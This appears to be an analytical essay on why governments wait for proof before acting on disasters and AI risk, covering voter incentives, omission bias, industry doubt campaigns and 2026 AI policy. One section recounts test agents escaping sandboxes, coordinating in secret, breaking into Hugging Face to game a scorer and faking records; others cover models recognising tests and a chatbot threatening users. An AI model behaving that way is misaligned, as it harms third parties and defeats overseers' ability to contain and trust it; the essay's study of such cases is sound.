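Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.8 percentage points in a county, at roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Only payments to individuals had this effect, not help with collective tasks such as clearing debris. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

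Healy and Malhotra also estimated the return on preparedness spending. A 1 percent increase over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent. Because damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, the reduction was worth about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for every dollar spent. Including savings in later cycles raised the estimate to about $15 per dollar, assuming 4 percent annual interest and protection that loses 6 percent of its value each year.

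That figure is imprecise. The standard error of the estimate implies a 95 percent interval from about $3 to $27, which doesn't account for uncertainty about the interest and depreciation rates. The figure is also an average over past projects. Governments probably fund the most urgent projects first, as Healy and Malhotra acknowledge, so the next dollar may save less. Even a saving of $3 per dollar spent would be a good return.

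Nobody doubted that floods and hurricanes were real, so a lack of proof can't explain why the government spent so little on preparing for them. If leaders have this little incentive to prepare for a familiar danger, they have the same reason to wait on a disputed one such as AI, and they can more easily justify waiting by citing the lack of proof.

But voters may like prevention more than these election results suggest. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021. Asked which the government should put first, 69 percent chose prevention and 20 percent chose relief. The survey also described imaginary governors running for re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on disasters, while others had refused to. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending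 more on relief. A second survey in 2023 also found a preference for prevention.

People don't always vote the way they answer surveys, so Gilens and colleagues also looked for ballot measures on disaster prevention. Voters had approved 9 of the 11 they found (82 percent), compared with 75 percent of legislative referendums in general. With so few cases, the difference amounts to less than one referendum, but the results show that voters will pay for prevention when asked directly.

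Both studies could be right. Survey respondents learned exactly what a governor had spent on prevention, but real voters hear much more about relief, because it follows a disaster that is already in the news. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters can't reward spending they don't know about. Politicians may also misjudge voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarizes a 2022 study of state legislators, reports that they typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one, so some of them may be avoiding blame they would never have faced.

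### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

People can also prefer waiting without calculating anything, because harm they cause feels worse than harm they allow. Psychologists call this preference omission bias when it leads people to choose the more harmful course. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 students to imagine a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it but has fatal side effects. The students named the highest death rate from the vaccine at which the government should still make it compulsory. A vaccine that killed 9 in 10,000 would still save one life per 10,000 children, but only 9 percent of the students accepted a rate that high, and 23 percent would accept no deaths from the vaccine at all.

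When the researchers said that the vaccine would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway, 47 percent of the students accepted a vaccine death rate of 9 in 10,000. Many students seem to have objected to killing children who would otherwise have lived, even if more children would survive overall. In a pilot study, one participant wrote that if the vaccinated child died, "I would be more responsible for his death".

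In a second experiment, Ritov and Baron tested the effect of missing information. On average, students would accept a vaccine for their own child if it caused up to about 5.5 deaths per 10,000. When the same students were told that only certain children were susceptible to the side effects and no available test could identify them, the average fell to about 4.4, although the question was still about the overall death rate. When they were told that susceptibility depended on the level of a chemical in the body, which also couldn't be measured, the average fell to 3.2. Not knowing which children were susceptible to the disease itself made no difference.

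The students therefore treated missing information as a reason not to act, but not as a reason to worry about waiting. A government that thinks this way will give much more weight to doubts about a new rule's side effects than to doubts about the danger the rule is meant to reduce.

Ritov and Baron also mention a real decision not to seed hurricane clouds, even though seeding would weaken the storms and reduce the damage. Some people defended the decision because seeding would also change who suffered the damage, and officials would be responsible to those people.

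Some students may have objected to compulsion rather than to the vaccine, and the critique *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* argues that studies of this kind have not convincingly shown either that people are generally reluctant to vaccinate or that such reluctance would be a bias. Ritov and Baron write that most of their participants showed no bias, which is hard to reconcile with the 9 percent in their first experiment. A later study asked parents a similar question about an imaginary flu vaccine. MPR News' *Psychological biases play a part in vaccination decisions* (2015) reports that parents who objected to a real childhood vaccine would accept, on average, at most 2.4 deaths per 10,000 from the imaginary one, compared with 10 from the flu.

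Omission bias doesn't always favour ignoring a warning. Postponing the Challenger launch was an omission, so the bias should have helped the engineers who wanted to wait for warmer weather, but the launch schedule evidently mattered more. With AI, a company acts by releasing a new model, and a government acts by restricting it. A government that waits may feel it has done nothing, even though its inaction lets the release go ahead.

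### When fear of blame leads to action

Fear of blame can also produce needless precautions. In the example above, a leader whom voters would blame for twice the preventable loss gains from acting once the probability exceeds half a percent, but the country gains only if it exceeds 1 percent. Leaders may also take needless precautions if voters don't notice the cost of a measure or blame someone else for it.

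After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government invested heavily in preventing further attacks on passenger jets. Healy and Malhotra suggest that it may have focused too much on airline security because voters could easily see it. A politician who relaxed the checks would have risked blame for the next attack. The swine influenza programme may be another example, since one of the advisers counted the harm from a pandemic without a vaccine but none from a false alarm. Ritov and Baron note that people in positions of responsibility sometimes prefer harmful actions to less harmful omissions.

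Some leaders may even have gained votes by preparing early. In the late 1990s, under President Bill Clinton, the Federal Emergency Management Agency's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the Democrats' vote share shifted 1.9 points more in their favour in the counties involved than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only a hint, because the counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme was credited with limiting the damage.

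A disaster elsewhere can also change the incentive. Experts had warned about weak levees in California's Central Valley, but the state took large-scale action only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. The next year, 64 percent of California voters approved $4.1 billion in flood-control bonds. Support was 67 percent in Los Angeles County, which most of the spending would not directly protect. Public concern may not last. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and other flood defences as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, when asked a somewhat different question, only 2 percent of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern.

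### Doubt as a tactic

A company that sells a dangerous product gains from every year the government waits for proof. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook". Drawing on *Merchants of Doubt*, a 2010 book by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, they write that industries used it in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Each time, companies promoted biased research that cast doubt on the danger, then told the public there wasn't enough evidence to act.

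S. J. Green was head of research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s and helped run its campaign to delay action on smoking. After he left, he wrote that demanding scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay", and that guilty parties usually respond this way first. He said governments should instead do whatever was reasonable in the circumstances. Green's "always" goes too far, because the UN inspectors who asked for more time in Iraq were not guilty of anything, but he is a good witness to what his own company was doing.

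Casper and colleagues think the same tactic could delay rules on AI. They print three unlabelled quotations, each arguing that the evidence doesn't yet justify a proposed measure, and invite readers to guess which came from the AI debate. The quotations come from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress against a California AI bill.

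The resemblance to the tobacco industry's arguments is striking but proves little, since an honest sceptic and a lobbyist trying to delay action would say much the same things. The evidence also differed. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had reported that smoking causes lung cancer, so the industry was disputing a danger that researchers had measured. People who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe are mostly pointing out that nobody has observed one.

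Casper and colleagues also criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, an article in which 17 researchers called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt measures that are hard to reverse. Five of the 17 had company ties that the article didn't disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI businesses. A later note on the website mentioned that some of them had unlisted affiliations, without saying which.

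Readers should have been told about those ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong. The other 12 writers made the same argument, and in many cases the earlier calculations about waiting would support a high standard of evidence for measures that are hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence-based policy as a single group. An undisclosed interest is a reason to check someone's facts more carefully and to ask what evidence would change their mind.

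It also matters whether the person asking for evidence is withholding it. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI search assistant, sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down possible dangers in their products, because the documents could help someone sue them. Companies that follow this advice will have less evidence to share when a government asks. A company that demanded proof of danger while withholding its own test results would deserve much more suspicion than an academic who found the evidence weak.

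The comparison with tobacco has also become less apt in one respect, because leaders of the AI industry have asked for regulation. In September 2026 President Donald Trump asked on social media when the leaders of any other industry had called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and he meant this as a reason to distrust their warnings. Some AI companies may hope that rules will burden their competitors more than themselves, and their motives deserve the same scrutiny as those of companies that want no rules.

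### AI before the November 2026 elections

By mid-September 2026, some members of Congress seemed to think that waiting to act on AI had become riskier than acting. Hale (2026), in *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'*, reported for TechRadar that lawmakers wanted to set up guardrails before the congressional elections on 3 November.

*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes what happened in Congress just after several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that the companies' products could threaten human existence. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme for assessing and monitoring AI systems. Other pairs of Republicans and Democrats promoted a "kill switch" requirement and a broader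 bill on the most capable models.

Hawley and Blumenthal wrote in a letter that recent break-ins by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about whether such systems could damage the country's computer infrastructure. A letter like this makes waiting a little riskier for politicians, because voters could point to it later if something went wrong. But it covers only damage to computer systems, and the evidence for that danger is much stronger than the evidence that AI could cause human extinction.

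The leaders who could schedule a vote were less worried. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing about AI before a six-week recess that ends after Election Day, and said that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Johnson was objecting to the harm regulation could do to innovation and Trump was denying the danger, so neither was asking for more proof in those remarks. Both may be sincere, but one would also expect such remarks from politicians who think voters will punish them sooner for visible harm from regulation than for a danger that hasn't materialised.

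Johnson's decision to wait fits Weaver's description of keeping an awkward question off the agenda, although the House normally takes a long break before an election. The new bills are only weak evidence that the incentive has changed. Sponsoring a bill carries little risk for a politician and earns some credit even if it never passes, whereas voting for a rule that burdens companies invites blame. Solender notes that Congress tends to cooperate across party lines after crises, as it did on infrastructure, semiconductors and gun safety after the COVID-19 pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Public concern about AI could fade as quickly as concern about the levees apparently did in New Orleans.

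In June, the Trump administration acted on thin evidence when it issued an order that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The immediate burden fell mostly on Anthropic and its customers. A law covering every developer would create many more opponents, so the June order is weak evidence of whether politicians would accept the blame for such a law.

The election may not settle the question. Healy and Malhotra could compare thousands of counties over five elections because disaster spending differed from place to place. But federal AI policy is the same everywhere, and voters will also be thinking about prices, immigration and Trump. Candidates have made different promises on AI, so researchers could compare the results of candidates who wanted early rules with those of similar candidates who wanted to wait. Even then, a candidate who loses after supporting AI regulation may have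 lost for some other reason.

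## What can present evidence about AI danger establish?

Politicians who call the evidence on AI too thin may be right, even if they are protecting themselves. An AI system would cause a disaster only if it were capable of the harmful task, a person used it for that task or the system did it unprompted, and the safeguards failed. Most of the evidence available in 2026 is about only one of these conditions, and much of it comes from the companies that sell the systems.

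### What capability tests measure

A capability test gives a model questions or tasks and scores the results. If the model succeeds, it can do the task, at least under those conditions. A failure is less informative, because a better prompt might have produced a success. In a log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its 2024 evaluations left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of seriously underestimating capabilities was low.

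Tests are most informative when the test is nearly the same as the harmful act, as it can be in computer security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company's tests of GPT-6 Astra before its release. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of attacks on known software flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in its training data. So OpenAI built a new benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra attacked them far more successfully than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser, and it built an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file. Because these tests required Astra to carry out the attacks, anyone who doubts that it can do so has to doubt OpenAI's account.

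In biology, there is a large gap between test results and actual danger, since answering questions about viruses is different from growing one. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. It added that passing these tests isn't a strong argument that the risk is high either, and called this a "zone of ambiguity". Finding out whether a model's knowledge helps people in a laboratory requires testing it with people doing laboratory work.

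### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of uplift in a physical laboratory. Uplift is how much AI improves people's ability to do a task compared with the tools they already had. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them all a four-hour lesson in using AI models. They then randomly assigned 77 to have access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and 76 to have only the rest of the internet.

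For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody told them how to do the tasks or which materials to use. The main measure was how many completed three of the tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

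The trial had little power because it recorded only nine successes in total. Its 95 percent confidence interval included AI users being anywhere from about a quarter to 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they found, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its result is therefore weak evidence against a moderate effect, as the Danish mask trial's was.

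Other results suggested that AI helped. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and 69 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86 percent probability that the effect is positive.

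These figures prove little, though people who think the danger is exaggerated can cite the 5.2 and 6.6 percent, and people who are worried can cite the 1.42. The model's estimate for the three-task sequence was 1.32, which would mean about two more successes per hundred novices if 6.6 percent succeed without AI. The upper end of the interval, 2.35, would mean about nine more. Whether two or nine more matters depends on how many people would try to make a weapon and how many people they could kill, which no laboratory trial can measure.

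The trial could also underestimate or overestimate real uplift. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and a determined group would probably learn to use the models better. But the participants received a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, and some tasks were simpler than in reality. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

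The models tested in the paper were out of date by the time it appeared on 18 February 2026. Most of the trial used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end, and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. Anthropic published a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 eight days before the paper appeared. Anthropic complains of the same problem with a wet-lab trial that it supported. If each trial takes six months to run and publish, a government that waits for proof of uplift will always get it for an older model. Old results are still useful as a baseline for later trials. If a repeat with newer models found a much bigger effect, that would be strong evidence that uplift had grown.

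Before the trial, experts and forecasters with strong records predicted that 12 percent of people without AI and 27 percent of people with it would complete the three tasks. They overestimated both the number of successes and the benefit of AI. This is a reason to discount confident predictions about laboratory uplift. But one wrong forecast doesn't show that forecasters overestimate AI danger in general, and forecasts of extinction can't be checked this way.

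### Agents that broke out of a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without access to the internet or to one another. Most of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

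According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an agent with an impossible task left a message on 8 July in a shared store of software packages, where other agents found it. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and took credentials and some private data.

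The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had already worked out the hidden string, but they had read that the scorer would also check how they obtained it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not help them.

A single case can prove that something is possible, and this one proves that AI agents can get out of a sandbox, cooperate in large numbers and break into another company without anyone telling them to. Their instructions limited them to the specified flaw, and some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and then carried on, so they didn't attack merely because nobody had stated the rules. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent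 joined in. A few refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical."

METR's investigation of the incident did not cover the questions that matter most for judging the risk of catastrophe: whether the agents would have done something much more harmful in other circumstances, whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, and how training produced the behaviour. The agents attacked a company to cheat on a test, parts of which were impossible. A sceptic can fairly say that they were only cheating, but cheating was enough of a reason for them to carry out the attack. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access that might be useful to the group.

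Sceptics can also point out that OpenAI had left off the safeguards it uses in its products. When it later tested the same kind of task with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by as much as a hundredfold or more, though a hundredfold fall from 50 percent still leaves one run in 200. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it improved that system using what it learned from the incident, so this is a fairly easy test.

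METR had unusually good access, including about 1,300 records of what agents had done and reasoned, and it accepted no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. But its investigators had only six days on site. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. About 7 percent of the records contained actions that the agents had faked. All the faked actions METR found were small tests, but records that an agent can alter are weaker evidence of what it did.

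OpenAI had received warnings too. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access. In early July, agent activity crashed the shared software store. Security staff rebuilt it, which also erased the message board, and OpenAI restarted the tests. The leaders handling the crash didn't know about the board, so they lacked evidence, already available to others in the company, that would have made the crash look more alarming. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several signs and failed to act on them, and OpenAI accepts that with hindsight some should have prompted an earlier response.

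OpenAI now calls the break-in a "warning shot". One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major one that "might be the last one we get". The incident can't support that guess about the future, but it is strong evidence for the more modest claim that developers can't assume their tests are contained.

### Behaviour provoked in the laboratory

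Researchers can set up a temptation and see what a model does, without waiting for an incident. After the break-in, OpenAI added "honeypots" to the hardest ExploitGym tasks, which were fake targets that a model could attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. Both models ran without the safeguards that users would encounter.

A laboratory test like this can show that a model will misbehave in a given situation, but not how often that situation arises. The 56 percent is therefore not an estimate of how often GPT-5.6 Sol attacks anything in ordinary use. Astra's result was clean, but OpenAI had been training its models to avoid the kind of behaviour seen in the incident, and then tested Astra on a simulation of the incident. The improvement is probably real, but it is limited evidence of how Astra would behave in situations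 OpenAI hasn't anticipated.

Models may also recognise a test. The agents in July reasoned at length about how the scorer would judge them, and at least 20 percent of those METR examined showed interest in tampering with their own records. A model that can reason this way could also behave well only when it expects someone to check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company can't make guarantees about a technology that may become better able to "detect and manipulate testing". OpenAI's clean honeypot result would look the same if Astra had noticed the trap, though nothing OpenAI has published suggests that it did.

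Even a model that treats tests and real use alike can behave differently after release. Suppose it does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks would miss this about 90 percent of the time, but a million tasks in real use would produce about 100 cases a day if the model did that many daily. Users also give models new tools and look for ways round their safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. Agents working together can do things that one agent can't, and METR thinks the group in July reached several goals that no single agent of similar ability would have. Models can also behave worse in tests than after release, since OpenAI's agents behaved far worse in the test than they would have with the product's safeguards on.

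### Acting when a test can't rule out the danger

Developers therefore often have to decide what to do with a result that proves neither danger nor safety. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which include stronger protection against theft of the model and filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed them, but its policy at the time required them unless it could show that a model was far enough below the danger threshold.

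OpenAI did something similar that July with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs for its users. OpenAI treated the system as "High" risk in biology and added safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice do severe harm.

The safeguards on Opus 4 may have been unnecessary. Participants in the biology trial had access to models including Opus 4 with its filters off, and they did not clearly benefit. But the trial was too small to show that the safeguards were unnecessary, and Anthropic reports that they came at a reasonable cost to the company. By the earlier formula, a precaution that costs little is worth taking even if the danger is improbable.

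OpenAI faced a similar problem in computer security with its model Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of its scale. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, from a few days of results. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring Astra's reasoning wherever the model could act on its own.

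On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. By its own assessment, the warning was correct, and the company had taken precautions 25 days before it was sure. The pause was much less disruptive than cancelling the model, and more evidence was certain to arrive soon because OpenAI was collecting it. Temporary measures make most sense under these conditions.

OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical rating, judging that its safeguards were good enough, and limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers, such as filters and monitoring, would have to catch the remaining 8.5 percent. The evidence of danger was by now quite strong, so the release depended on evidence that the safeguards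 work, which is harder to establish because attackers keep trying new methods.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Much more expensive measures have not always lasted. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI policy research group, explains that in 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic replaced this commitment in February 2026.

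Anthropic gave three reasons: ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards at the higher levels that a single company might be unable to build. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but found that models came close to thresholds without clearly crossing them. This uncertainty led Anthropic to add safeguards itself, but made "a weak external case" for asking others to do the same.

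The company also argued that pausing alone might make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In the earlier formula, a pause by one company prevents only a small share of the loss if its rivals continue, so it could be a poor measure even if the danger were certain. This is a serious argument, but any developer can use it, and if they all act on it, none of them will pause. A promise to stop is also most valuable when stopping is expensive, which is when a company has the most reason to break it.

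The new policy still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will also delay if it has "strong evidence" that all its main competitors have contained the risk and it hasn't matched them. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies. Uncertainty about a model's danger used to be a reason for more caution, and still is for safeguards, but uncertainty about competitors now releases the company from its promise to delay.

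A later version of the policy makes clear that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks fit, and companies do sometimes pause without proof. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the Hugging Face break-in and the still preliminary evidence about Astra. OpenAI decided for itself when the new safeguards were good enough to resume.

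## Do policymakers ask for conclusive evidence of AI danger?

Advocates of AI regulation sometimes accuse politicians of refusing to take precautions without proof of danger, and a few American statements from 2024 fit that description fairly well. By late 2026, though, the most powerful opponents of AI rules were mostly denying the danger or warning about China, and several governments had already legislated without proof. Anthropic and OpenAI have also taken precautions when their tests were inconclusive.

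The argument in 2024 was largely about SB 1047, a bill California's legislature passed that year. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the bill would have required the largest AI developers to undergo outside safety audits and build a "kill switch" to shut models down, and it would have clarified their legal liability for harm.

| Speaker | Evidence asked for | Measure opposed | Other objections |
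|---|---|---|---|
| Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, 2024 | Scientific evidence of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models | SB 1047 | American competitiveness |
| Gavin Newsom, governor of California, 2024 | "Empirical evidence and science" | SB 1047 | The bill picked out models by size, not use |
| Martin Casado, venture capitalist, 2024 | How much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems | Any new set of rules for AI | None |
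| David Sacks, White House AI adviser until March 2026 | None specified, though he saw "no evidence" for the gravest claims | Federal approval of new models | Delay, China, the companies' motives |
| President Donald Trump, September 2026 | None | Almost any new regulation | China, economic growth |
| Representative Brett Guthrie, October 2026 | An "immediate threat" | A pause in AI development | China, and the difficulty of enforcing a pause |

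### Asking for evidence in 2024

Lofgren, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, and several colleagues wrote to Newsom to oppose SB 1047. In the part of the letter that Casper and colleagues reprint, the signatories claimed there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties or create weapons. They granted that the risks might justify one of the precautions they were criticising, but thought that "current evidence suggests otherwise".

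The signatories were right that no AI model had caused such a disaster, but that was weak evidence of safety, since the bill was aimed mainly at models that did not exist yet. They weren't asking for conclusive evidence, only for more than a little, which is reasonable to want before making companies liable. Wanting more evidence is a poor objection to outside audits, though, because audits are a way of getting it.

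Newsom wrote in his veto message that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before protecting the public. His main complaint was that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, so a small model in a dangerous setting would escape it. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry. That may also be right, since several of the largest developers fought the bill.

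We can judge whether people meant what they said about evidence by what they do when it changes. On 18 September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of tests and attacked other companies, Newsom told state agencies to recommend by 16 November how California could require outside evaluators and a kill switch. Both ideas were in SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed. Ro Khanna, who had signed the 2024 letter, now wanted to "ban self-improving AI" and make developers criminally liable, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). Both men also had political reasons to change position, since the public had become alarmed and Newsom will probably run for president in 2028. Still, people who wanted evidence ought to respond this way when some arrives. The two years of waiting may have done harm, though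 nobody can say whether the bill's audits would have caught the weaknesses in OpenAI's tests.

Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, set the most demanding condition, arguing that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Marginal risk is the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do without it. It is right to ask how much AI adds to any particular danger, and asking this in June 2026 would probably have prevented the suspension of Fable 5.

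Casado's condition is much harder to defend when it applies to all new rules. A trial with 153 novices could not settle the marginal risk for one danger, laboratory biology, and its results described models that were already out of date. The condition would also block rules that make companies publish their test results, which outsiders need to estimate marginal risk.

### Denying the danger, and pointing to China

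According to MeriTalk, Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, asked "what's the immediate threat?" on 8 October 2026 while arguing that a global pause would be hard to enforce and that "China's not going to stop". He wanted Congress to concentrate on specific risks, such as cybersecurity and bioterrorism. He said that he opposed doing nothing as much as he opposed a moratorium, and he supported requiring a kill switch. His question sounds like a demand for proof when quoted alone, but he apparently found the existing evidence good enough for moderate measures, though not for a pause.

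In May 2025, David Sacks said on a podcast that losing control of a superintelligence and widespread job loss were "legitimate things to worry about", but that companies were hyping them "to a level that there's simply no evidence for". *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), an admiring article, quotes him immediately asking what Anthropic's agenda was. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic warning that AI could kill everyone.

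Much of the evidence of AI danger comes from AI companies, so it is fair to ask about their motives. Anthropic also substantially funds Public First Action, a group that favours AI regulation. The group spent more than $3 million supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and won a seat in Congress in November, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). But a company can have a selfish reason for saying something true, and letting independent investigators see its systems is a better way to check its claims than guessing at its motives.

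In a post of 13 September, discussed in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), Sacks conceded that he doesn't see what developers see in their laboratories, and told them they could slow down without the government's permission. His lack of access is a good reason to want rules that make companies share their evidence. Yet he opposed a proposed body for testing models before release, comparing it to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He objected that the queue would slow American companies and China would win. In June he had defended the order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, for which the government published very little evidence. The order was temporary, which partly excuses this, but he seems to ask for less evidence when he likes the measure.

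In a series of posts on 14 September 2026, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax without asking for evidence. He also called efforts to limit the technology a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He predicted in the posts that AI and data centres would be the greatest engine of economic development in history. The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said Trump meant "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". Johnson added that "we've all seen this movie before", according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*.

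Better evidence of danger does little to answer the argument about China, because an American pause would still achieve little if Chinese developers built the same systems soon afterwards. The same is true of a pause by one company if its rivals carried on. It would be more useful to know whether China would also slow down and whether either country could check that the other had. The argument is much weaker against rules that barely slow anyone, such as a requirement to report accidents.

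Some Republicans disagreed with Trump. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax", although he wanted the industry to take the lead in regulating itself. MeriTalk reports that Senator Josh Hawley said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, but still proposed making companies liable when they design agents recklessly. Liability lets legislators act without settling how large the danger is, since a company whose agents do no harm pays nothing. It is less useful against the worst cases, because no company could pay for a catastrophe and there might be no survivors to bring a lawsuit.

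### Governments that acted without proof

The European Parliament passed the EU AI Act in March 2024, six months before Newsom's veto and long before the break-ins of 2026. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess their risks and report serious incidents. Casper and colleagues set 15 goals for rules that produce evidence. By February 2025 the EU had fully met nine of them, and the United States had met one.

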